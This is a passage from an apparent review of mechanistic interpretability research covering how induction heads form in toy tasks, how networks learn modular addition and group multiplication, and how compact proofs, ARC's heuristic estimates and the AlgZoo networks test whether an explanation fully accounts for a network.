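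One test used new characters, randomly labelled 0 or 1, so the model had to rely on context. Another used familiar characters that did not appear earlier in the sequence, so it had to rely on memory. A larger share of bursty sequences improved performance on the first test and reduced it on the second. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect, as did giving a character several possible labels or using more varied drawings of it. The effect of varied drawings surprised Chan and colleagues, since the variation makes the task harder, but it hampered memorising more than the use of context.

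When all characters were equally common, no model did well on both tests. In natural language, the frequency of the *n*th most common word is roughly proportional to $1/n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ near 1, a pattern called Zipf's law. When the characters followed this law with $\alpha = 1$, the model memorised the ten most common ones and still used the context for new ones. When the distribution was more skewed, it could no longer use the context. Recurrent networks, an older architecture, never beat chance on the first test, even with the same data and number of parameters.

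Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) found that 530 people learning a rule responded to the diversity and redundancy of the examples much as transformers did (*Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*). So the effect of the data isn't unique to transformers, even if some architectures can't benefit from it.

Variety in position also matters. If the token to be copied is always the same distance back, a head can just attend to that distance. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) argues that the diversity of these distances in training influences whether a model learns an induction head or this shortcut.

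Evidence from ordinary text supports part of this. Duplicating highly repetitive training text made induction heads form earlier in small Pythia models, which fits the result on burstiness. But copying a label is enough to pass the first test of Chan and colleagues, so their results may not extend to abstractive few-shot tasks. The HAPAX model learned those tasks about as well as a normal model even though its training hardly rewarded copying. Its text was as bursty as usual, though, so it doesn't test burstiness directly. The effects of skew and of the number of classes are harder to check, because changing the word frequencies of English makes the text unnatural.

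### The Markov-chain task

It is hard to say exactly what a half-trained model is doing in Chan and colleagues' task. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) introduces a task where we can calculate each strategy's predictions and compare them with the model's. Each sequence comes from a new Markov chain, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. The chain's probabilities are random, so the model has to estimate them from the sequence itself.

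Suppose there are two symbols, and one chain has these probabilities:

| Current symbol | Next is A | Next is B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the long run, this chain produces A three quarters of the time. Now suppose that the model has read

A A A A B B B A A A A B

and must predict the next symbol. An untrained model gives each symbol a probability of 0.5. A single-token (or unigram) strategy counts how often each symbol has occurred. Eight of the 12 symbols are A, so it gives A a probability of 0.67 and B 0.33.

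A bigram strategy counts only what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol, B. Let $c_{ij}$ be the number of times that symbol *j* has followed symbol *i*, $N_i$ the number of times that anything has followed *i*, and *k* the number of symbols. If all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate is

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

B has followed B twice and A has followed it once, so the estimated probability of another B is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6. The true value is 0.7. The single-token strategy wrongly gives A the higher probability here, because A is more common overall even though B tends to follow B.

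A two-layer transformer can make the bigram prediction with the induction circuit. The induction head divides its attention among all the positions that follow a B, and averaging the symbols there gives their proportions. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head.

On long sequences from this chain, the average losses are:

| Strategy | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.69 |
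| Single-token | 0.56 |
| Bigram | 0.40 |

Edelman and colleagues found that two-layer models passed through these three strategies in order. The loss soon fell to the single-token level, barely improved for a long time, and then dropped abruptly to near the bigram level. One-layer models never showed the second drop. When each symbol depended on the two before it, larger models went through four stages, the last of which used both preceding symbols.

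The single-token strategy is easy to find because it only requires spreading attention evenly, which an untrained network already does. The bigram strategy requires two changes that are of little use separately. If the first layer still spreads its attention evenly, every position holds a blend of all the earlier symbols, so looking for a B barely distinguishes one position from another. If the second layer doesn't look for matches, a record of predecessors doesn't help. Near the plateau, the improvement is roughly proportional to the product of the two changes. If each has a strength of 0.01, the product is only 0.0001, so the training signal is very weak.

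Counting single symbols during the plateau may also delay learning of the bigram strategy. Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains where counting single symbols predicts no better than giving every symbol equal probability. These models learned the bigram strategy much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

Edelman and colleagues left open how far their findings extend to natural language. Barez and colleagues describe something similar in early checkpoints of language models, which predict from token frequencies and whose predictions don't improve when a pair of tokens repeats. But a language model can learn general frequencies from its training data, whereas the toy model has to count symbols in each new sequence. The claim that the simpler strategy delays the better one comes only from the toy task.

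### Why the change is abrupt

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) simplified the Omniglot task by replacing the pictures with random vectors. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier, and it reproduced the effects of training data that Chan and colleagues had found. There were 32 labels, eight of which appeared in each prompt. Accuracy first rose slowly from 1/32 towards 1/8, as the network learned to guess one of the labels in the prompt, and then jumped to nearly 100%.

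Reddy next replaced the two heads with two adjustable numbers. One, $\beta$, sets how strongly each token attends to its predecessor, and the other, $\alpha$, sets how strongly the query attends to a label whose recorded predecessor matches it. With *N* examples in the prompt, the share of attention that the correct label receives is approximately

$$\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}, \qquad y = \alpha\,\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+N}$$

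For eight examples, this gives:

| Matching strength α | Previous-token strength β | Attention to the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.88 |

The two attention steps and the classifier are nested, each inside the next, with the classifier turning the attended label into an answer. At the start of training, only the classifier can improve, by learning to favour labels that are in the prompt. That makes matching useful, and both attention steps then develop rapidly. To test this, Reddy used only eight labels and put all of them in every prompt, so that favouring labels in the prompt gave no advantage. Only two of six runs then learned the task.

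The crude strategy helps the better one form here, but hinders it in the Markov-chain task. This is probably because guessing from the prompt trains the classifier, which the full solution also needs, while counting symbols doesn't train anything the bigram strategy still needs. So there may be no general rule about whether partial solutions speed up learning. Reddy also notes that many language models use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, which may make the slow phase unnecessary.

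Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened more directly by holding selected activations at ideal values from the first step of training while the rest of the network learned. They call this clamping. It is roughly the opposite of ablation, because it supplies a working part instead of removing one.

Their sequences show two characters with labels and then one of the characters again. The labels change from one sequence to the next, so memorising them is useless. With 50 characters and five labels, accuracy stayed at about 50% for a while, as the model guessed between the two labels in front of it, and then rose to 99.99%. They clamped different parts of a network with a single second-layer head:

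| Supplied from the start | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The previous-token step and copying | A nearly smooth decline |
| The previous-token step and matching | A smooth decline |

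Singh and colleagues concluded that three subcircuits have to develop together: one records the previous token, one finds the match, and one copies the label to the output. Each is learned fairly smoothly when the other two already work. Increasing the number of labels delayed the phase change by slowing down copying, which earlier accounts had taken to be easy while concentrating on the other two subcircuits. Increasing the number of characters also delayed the phase change, by slowing down matching.

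They also found that when the network had eight second-layer heads, all of them did some induction. The strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy, and so did the other seven together without it. Networks with only one second-layer head still learned the task, but later. Extra heads can therefore speed up training and remain afterwards as spares, which may partly explain why removing induction heads does so little damage in some larger models.

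Singh and colleagues suggested that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they didn't test this. In another toy task, where a model has to recall which token was paired with a given one, *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) measured how long the plateau lasts:

$$T_{\text{plateau}} = 0.55\, N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\, N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

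Doubling the vocabulary makes the plateau about 1.7 times as long, and doubling the number of pairs makes it about 4.8 times as long. This agrees with the suggestion about vocabulary, but the formula was fitted to small synthetic vocabularies, and natural text doesn't consist of lists of pairs.

Two results from training on ordinary text fit the general account. Olsson and colleagues' smeared keys supply the previous-token step, and they made the phase change come earlier in two-layer models, as the clamping results would predict. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that the training examples with the most influence on induction heads are spread evenly over training, although the heads' scores jump. The heads continued to develop even when the experimenters hid 95% of the training samples during the jump. So the jump seems to come from how the network's parts depend on each other, not from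 the arrival of special data. Neither result shows that language models have the same three subcircuits.

### In-context solutions that fade

Chan and colleagues trained their models for about 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues trained for up to 50 million, using only bursty sequences. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports that the ability to use labels from the context appeared, peaked and then faded, while the training loss kept falling. The context was always enough to solve the task, so the task did not obviously require a change of strategy.

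The decline also occurred in deeper models. More characters slowed it, and a Zipf-like distribution with $\alpha = 1$ delayed it. The decline still occurred when the experimenters replaced the pictures with token vectors from LLaMA models, sorted into 3,200 groups of five similar tokens. Penalising large weights seemed to prevent it, at least for the length of the runs. Reddy's smaller network never showed the decline, and Reddy suggested that larger networks may slowly memorise a finite dataset.

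Size can't be the whole explanation. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in two-layer attention-only models. They showed the model two familiar characters with their labels swapped. Early in training it gave the swapped label, a sign that it was relying on the context, and later it gave the label it had been trained on, a sign that it was relying on memory.

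The later strategy still relied on the prompt as well as memory. If the right label was missing from the prompt, the model barely beat chance. It had learned which label belongs to each character, but it could only pick that label out of the prompt and copy it.

The two strategies share the second layer. At first, the first-layer heads record the previous token, so the second layer finds the label that follows a matching character. Later, the first-layer heads attend to the current token instead, and the second layer finds the label that the model associates with the character. When the experimenters put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, the network's behaviour hardly changed, except in versions from the very start of training. The heads that had been induction heads still copied labels, but they no longer did induction.

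The later strategy also helped the earlier one to form. On data that could be solved only by using the context, a new network stayed on a plateau for a long time, but it learned quickly if it started with the second layer of a fully trained network. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of competition and cooperation "coopetition".

They then made the in-context solution last by including an exact copy of the query drawing in the context. In the original task, the model has to match two different drawings of a character, which is harder than matching a drawing to a fixed label. With the exact copy, the in-context solution formed first and stayed, and it showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer model.

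A repeated token in text is always identical to its first occurrence, so on this account induction should last in language models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models in the one-billion-parameter class through ordinary pretraining, and its results agree. Induction appeared after about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B, after about 10 billion in OLMo 1B, and by the first available checkpoint, at 20 billion, in OLMoE. The models kept the ability, but the heads responsible for it changed. Most of the final induction heads appeared within about 1% of training, while some other heads that had been dominant lost the induction pattern.

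In pretraining, then, the heads that perform induction change, but the model doesn't lose induction as the toy models did. Yin and Steinhardt also saw many heads' induction scores drop as those heads became function vector heads. This resembles the change of role in the two-layer model, but they tracked scores and didn't test whether a change in earlier layers caused it. Whatever the cause, a researcher who identifies induction heads at one checkpoint can't assume that the same heads perform induction at another.

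Theoretical work suggests that use of the context might also fade because a class that is rare early in training eventually supplies enough examples to memorise. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified model that chooses between predicting from memory and predicting from context, and identified properties of the data that make prediction from context appear and later disappear.

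### How the variety of the data decides which circuit wins

In the Markov-chain task of Edelman and colleagues, every sequence came from a new chain, so the network could not memorise the chains. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) used a fixed set of chains. A network trained on these can either estimate the probabilities from the sequence or identify which chain in the set produced it.

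Suppose there are only two chains, the one in the table above and one that switches symbol 90% of the time. After A A A A B, a model that has memorised both can assign the first chain a probability of over 99%, and it gives another B a probability of about 0.7. Nothing has followed B yet, so the bigram strategy gives 0.5. Memorising works with less context, but it fails on a new chain.

Each strategy can use either single symbols or pairs, so there are four in all. The 2024 paper found that networks move between them depending on the number of chains and the length of training, and argued that general claims about in-context learning may not be possible.

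Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, identified the circuits behind the four strategies and what decides between them. They used chains with ten states and a two-layer transformer with MLP layers. The results depended on the number of chains in the training data:

| Chains in training | What the network learns |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | It memorises the chains and never forms an induction head |
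| About 94 to 7,000 | It forms a statistical induction head, then memorises the chains |
| More than about 7,000 | It forms a statistical induction head and keeps it |

The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. The induction head forms in about the same time however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with more chains. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gets more weight in the output, and so more of the training signal, which holds back the other. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) had already described the two as largely independent subcircuits that develop at different speeds.

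Gibson and colleagues tested this by changing the learning speeds. When they slowed down the learning of previous-token attention, the threshold roughly doubled. When they made memorising easier by telling the network which chain it was reading, the threshold rose about tenfold. At 94 chains, they trained 64 networks that differed only in random seed. Some formed the induction head early and others never did, with few cases in between, so a single run would have been misleading whether or not the head formed.

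The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity, because above it the network can't store and retrieve all the chains. The estimate of this threshold is less direct, since networks near it take so long to start memorising that Gibson and colleagues had to extrapolate from smaller numbers of chains. The extrapolation gave 7,000 chains, and a second method gave about 5,000.

The memorising circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head, works differently from an induction head. The first attention layer combines each symbol with the one before it, and an MLP layer turns each pair into a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence, and a second MLP layer uses the average to retrieve the right probabilities. Replacing the average with one from a different chain made the network predict as if its input came from that chain.

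The average plays much the same role as a function vector in a language model. The circuit can also handle new chains without an induction head if the vector is large enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities and the training data are varied enough. So a network can in principle learn to represent a task without induction, but this experiment doesn't show whether function vector heads in language models do so.

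Gibson and colleagues also explained how a network leaves the single-token plateau. Averaged over random chains, the next symbol is slightly more likely than usual to match the one before the current symbol. This weakly pushes the first layer to attend to the previous token, although the final circuit does not use this correlation. A similar weak correlation favours matching in the second layer. If the improvement depended only on the product of the two changes, the network would have no initial push towards either.

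As the theory predicted, removing the first correlation from the data made previous-token attention grow with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. The theory also predicts that the wait before the circuit forms grows roughly as $N/\log N$ for sequences of length *N*, so going from 256 to 512 symbols should make it about 1.8 times as long. This held in a simplified transformer trained with plain gradient descent, but the theory doesn't cover the more complex optimisers and position encodings that language models use.

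None of these experiments involved ordinary pretraining, and the thresholds of 94 and 7,000 apply only to this network and task. Natural text isn't divided into a countable list of tasks, so it is also unclear what the number of chains would correspond to there. The lesson more likely to apply to language models is that a circuit can become dominant because it forms early, even if another would eventually predict better.

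The starting weights can matter as much as the data. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied a broad class of synthetic tasks that includes both recalling pairs and following chains of associations. They proved that a handful of numbers can describe an attention-only network throughout training if it starts in a certain simple form. They showed by experiment, but did not prove, that networks starting elsewhere move towards that form. When several circuits could solve a task, the starting weights determined which one formed, with sharp boundaries between the outcomes. If large models are similarly sensitive, studies that train each model once, as Olsson and colleagues did, may miss circuits that another run would have produced.

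## Algorithmic toy tasks and what it means to understand a network fully

The simple rule for an induction head leaves about a quarter of a real head's contribution unexplained, even in a two-layer model. That model was trained on ordinary text, where nobody can say exactly what a head should compute. Arithmetic tasks remove that uncertainty, because we know the right answer for every input and can often test all of them. If researchers can explain any trained network completely, it should be one trained on arithmetic.

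### Adding on a circle

Modular addition wraps around, like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 gives 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, *a* and *b*, modulo 113. The network has four attention heads and an MLP layer of 512 neurons. It reads *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and predicts the sum.

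There are only 12,769 possible inputs. The team trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. The network soon memorised the training examples, getting all of them right while still failing on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen inputs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement called grokking.

The trained network adds angles on a circle. For a modulus *p*, it uses a few frequencies $w = 2\pi k/p$, where *k* is a whole number. Its embedding turns each number *a* into the coordinates $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. With *p* = 7 and *k* = 1, each step around the circle is 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. The angles add up to 462.9 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 102.9, which is the position of 2.

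Because the network holds coordinates and not angles, it can't simply add them. The attention and MLP layers instead compute the coordinates of the sum from products:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

For 5 + 4, these come to −0.22 and 0.97, the coordinates of 2. The output weights then give each candidate answer *c* a logit based on

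$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The values $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants for each candidate, so the output weights can store them. The result is 1 when *c* is the right answer and lower for every other candidate:

| Candidate *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
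| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer leads by 0.38. Adding a second wave, which peaks at the same place but falls off differently, increases the lead to 1.60. With a modulus of 113, a single frequency would give the best wrong answer a score of 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses five frequencies (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Weighted equally, their waves add up to 5 for the right answer and about −2 for an answer off by one.

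### Checking the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues first looked for these waves in the weights. The matrix that turns neuron activations into logits consists almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. A weighted sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits for all inputs, about 1.4 million numbers.

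They then intervened by removing frequencies from the logits. Removing any of the five greatly increased the loss, while removing any other did no harm. Keeping only the five *reduced* the loss by 70%, which suggests that everything else in the logits was mostly noise. When they blocked the ten directions that the output weights read, the loss rose to 5.27 nats, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

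Two of these ablations can also be used to track progress during training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the important frequencies are kept, and excluded loss is its loss when they are removed. Excluded loss should be high if the network relies on the circle, but low if it has memorised its examples, because memorised answers are spread over many frequencies.

For the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss on the training examples fell along with the ordinary loss, so the network was memorising. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was already switching to the circle, although the ordinary training and test losses barely moved. The test loss dropped suddenly only after that, as weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, removed the rest of the memorised solution. Without weight decay or some similar pressure,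 the networks never grokked.

The sudden jump therefore came after the circuit had formed, whereas an induction head's score rises during the jump. A full explanation can reveal changes like this that ordinary loss curves miss, since those curves show nothing happening for 8,000 passes. But the measures depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when a jump would come. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) has since addressed why training finds these waves, in a simpler two-layer network. It attributes them to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which frequencies that happen to start in a good position come to dominate.

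### The clock and the pizza

Other networks solve the same task differently. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues gave the algorithm above the name "clock" and described a second one, the "pizza". A pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle, which requires adding coordinates but not multiplying them.

For 5 and 4 with a modulus of 7, the midpoint is at 231.4 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 462.9 degrees again, the position of 2. The network can find the answer by comparing the midpoint with half of each candidate's angle, treating opposite directions as the same. For candidate 2, half the angle is 51.4 degrees, exactly opposite the midpoint, so 2 gets the highest score. Treating opposite directions as the same means taking an absolute value, which two neurons can compute together.

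This method has a weakness that the clock lacks. The midpoint's distance from the centre is

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|$$

which is 0.90 for 5 and 4. The sum 6 + 3 also gives 2, and its midpoint lies in the same direction, but 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so the distance is only 0.22. All the scores from this frequency are then about a quarter as large, and the network has to rely on other frequencies, at which the two numbers are not so nearly opposite. In a clock network, the logits depend only on the sum. A researcher can therefore distinguish the two algorithms by checking whether the logits also depend on the difference between *a* and *b*.

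According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Zhong and colleagues showed that training settings can determine which mechanism a network learns. The number of frequencies also varies, with small transformers typically using three to eight and one-layer MLP networks using about half the modulus, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113. The paper argues that a single, more abstract algorithm covers all these networks.

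Whether two networks "do the same thing" then depends on how abstractly we describe them. The clock and pizza algorithms both put numbers on circles and combine waves, but changing an intermediate step of the computation should affect them differently. Nanda and colleagues had good evidence for the clock in their network, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that transformers in general add this way.

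### Three accounts of one kind of network

The clock and the pizza are different algorithms that different networks learned. Researchers have also disagreed about networks trained in the same way on the same task.

The network has one hidden layer. It receives two elements of a group and must output their combination. A group is a set whose elements can be combined and undone according to a few rules. One example is the numbers from 0 to 112 under addition modulo 113. Another is $S_5$, the set of 120 ways to rearrange five items, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

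*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) generalised the clock. Mathematicians can represent each element of a group by a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for *x* and *y*, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate *z*. The comparison uses the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which is largest when *z* is correct. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and a rotation by θ has trace 2 cos θ, so the method reduces to the cosine in the table above.

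In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues (2023) recreated the same set-up for $S_5$ and reached a different conclusion. They found that each neuron responds the same way to all elements within certain subsets of the group. A typical neuron in the $S_5$ network doesn't fire if the combined rearrangement sends, say, item 2 to place 4. Otherwise it can fire, which raises the logits of rearrangements that don't send item 2 to place 4. Enough neurons of this kind could rule out every wrong answer without multiplying any matrices.

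Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier accounts described individual neurons correctly but left out how the neurons work together. Neither account specified exactly what each neuron computes or explained why the neurons' combined output should favour the right answer.

A case with three items shows how their circuit works. Suppose *y* swaps the items in places 1 and 2, and *x* then swaps the items in places 2 and 3. The item from place 1 ends in place 3, the one from place 2 in place 1, and the one from place 3 in place 2. The network has learned to label each place with an arbitrary number, such as 0, 1 and 3.

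There is one neuron for each pair of a starting place and a final place. To test whether the item from place 1 ends in place 2, its neuron looks up where *y* sends that item (place 2, labelled 1) and where an item must be for *x* to send it to place 2 (place 3, labelled 3). If these were the same place, the labels would cancel and the neuron would be silent. Here it subtracts the first label from the second and outputs 2. (It outputs 0 if the difference is negative.) This output lowers the logit of every rearrangement that sends the item from place 1 to place 2. The total reductions are:

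| Final places of items 1, 2 and 3 | Reduction in the logit |
|---|---|
| **3, 1, 2 (correct)** | **0** |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 |

The circuit always favours the right answer if the labels are all different. For any candidate, the label differences sum to zero over the items. A wrong candidate has at least one nonzero difference, so at least one difference must be positive, and the neuron for that difference fires.

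This account also explains a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues. Two matrix representations of $S_5$ both have dimension four, yet networks learn one far more often than the other. Wu and colleagues point out that the one learned more often needs at least 25 neurons, one for each pair of places, while the other needs at least 100.

Stander and colleagues supported their account with causal interventions as well as inspection, and the results were consistent with it. Wu and colleagues then ran the same interventions on a network for which the coset account could not hold and got qualitatively similar results. So an account can describe real features of the neurons and pass causal tests but still leave out much of the algorithm, even for a network with one hidden layer and 14,400 possible inputs.

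### What a stricter test would reject

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, swaps activations that an explanation treats as interchangeable. If the middle of a modular addition network represents only the sum, then 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 are interchangeable there, because both give 2 modulo 7. Swapping their activations should change nothing in a clock network. In a pizza network, the swap shrinks the scores at that frequency to a quarter of their size, so the test can reject the explanation.

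But it would not reject an explanation that explains too little. A hypothesis that treats no two activations as interchangeable passes because there is nothing to swap. As Wu and colleagues note, causal interventions provide no separate measure of how simple an explanation is.

Compact proofs do measure this. Jason Gross and colleagues developed the method in 2024 on networks that output the largest of four numbers, and Wu and colleagues applied it to groups. A computer program receives the network's weights and an explanation, and must prove that the network is right on at least a certain percentage of inputs. It could do this without an explanation by trying all the inputs. A good explanation should let the program prove nearly the same percentage with less computation.

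The program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. In the circuit described by Wu and colleagues, the group's symmetry means that checking one input is enough to cover them all. The program then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. If the ideal network gives the right answer a lead of 5, and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. If they could reduce it by 6, the program would prove nothing about that input.

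Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$, all of them essentially perfect at the task:

| Method | Average accuracy proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| Wu and colleagues' account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The proven accuracy averaged 50.4%, but the program proved at least 95% for 45 networks and nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit their explanation. In some, the labels differed from neuron to neuron, and in others, some pairs had no neuron. Yet all 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had described, so without the failed proofs, Wu and colleagues might well have claimed to understand all of them.

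A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the program has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves open, and the researchers may have made it more pessimistic than necessary. The coset account proves nothing, although it contains true and useful observations. An explanation with too many gaps fails this test even if it is partly right.

### Estimates instead of proofs

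The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, supported the work on compact proofs but saw problems with demanding a guarantee. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes judging an explanation by an estimate instead. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) drafted such an estimate for a network that outputs the largest of several numbers.

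A mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy is calculated from the network's weights, without counting how often it is right on a sample. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference with a function that returns 1 on all of a hundred tested inputs, although a simple calculation had suggested an average of 0. Sampling would suggest that the function probably always returns 1. A mechanistic estimate would use the test results only for those hundred inputs, because there is no known reason for the function to behave the same way elsewhere.

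ARC wants such estimates for events too rare to sample. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knows these conditions can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million samples in all.

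ARC conjectures that, given a suitable explanation of a network, a mechanistic estimator can always match random sampling with the same amount of computation. It calls this the matching sampling principle. An account that describes a network's parts fails this standard if it doesn't let anyone calculate how well the network performs. But a human doesn't have to be able to follow the explanation, which may be as long and unreadable as the network itself, so many interpretability researchers would not say that having one amounts to understanding the network.

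Surprise accounting is stricter. It counts, in bits, how surprising the network's success remains given the explanation, then adds the surprises in the explanation itself. A weight being positive when it could equally have been negative adds one bit, and two numbers agreeing to within one part in 2,048 adds 11. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it, meaning that training accounts for everything surprising about the network.

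This standard rejects explanations that merely list cases. A long enough list can account for any behaviour, but every entry counts against the explanation. Calculating a number takes judgment, because we have to decide what would have been unsurprising and can usually only guess how many bits of optimisation training supplied.

### AlgZoo

*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) is a set of networks from ARC, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, that are meant to be hard to explain by these standards. ARC released them during a debate over whether full understanding is a realistic goal for interpretability. The largest model ARC more or less understands has 32 parameters. ARC has failed to understand one with 432, despite substantial effort.

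These three models read a list of numbers and must give the position of the second largest. For the list 3, 9, 7, the answer is the third position. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a small set of neurons:

$$h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}(W_{hh} h_t + W_{hi} x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current number, $h_t$ holds the neurons' values, and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. After the last number, a third matrix turns these values into a logit for each position.

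| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | Fully understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

In a list of two, the second largest is the smaller number. *AlgZoo* gives hand-written weights that solve this perfectly. After the network reads both numbers, one neuron holds the second minus the first, and the other holds the first minus the second, each only if the result is positive. The active neuron shows which number is smaller.

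The trained version of this network is slightly inaccurate. Its logits depend on a weighted difference between the two numbers, and the weights vary with the region the inputs fall in. In four regions the weights are unequal, but in a direction that can't cause an error. In the other two, the weights must be nearly equal to avoid errors, and they agree to within about one part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate that precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of inputs.

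The explanation takes about 40 bits to specify. The signs and rough sizes of the weights account for 14, the direction of the inequality in four regions for 4, and the two near-equalities for 22. ARC thinks it plausible that training supplied about as many bits, and therefore counts this network as fully understood.

The same method would fail on a deeper network because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and the computation needed to check them all would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights. For the 32-parameter model, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

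ARC looked for neurons with recognisable functions in the 432-parameter model. One neuron holds approximately the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. Others compare the latest number with the maximum of a list with one entry missing. These maxima are useful because removing the largest number from 3, 9, 7 lowers the maximum to 7, while removing any other number leaves it at 9. ARC used this idea to build a 99% accurate network by hand, but it needs 22 neurons.

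The trained network uses only 16 neurons, and ARC could describe only five of them in this way. Most of the other 11 have denser connections. The descriptions are also approximate, and the errors matter more as the neurons get more complex. Above all, nobody has been able to turn the partial account into a good estimate of the 95.3%.

ARC's open challenge is to find a mechanistic method that estimates this model's accuracy as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. With 100 random lists, a sampling estimate would typically be off by about 2 percentage points, and with 10,000 lists, by about 0.2. The method has to match sampling on average over many slightly altered copies of the network, since a single estimate could be right by luck.

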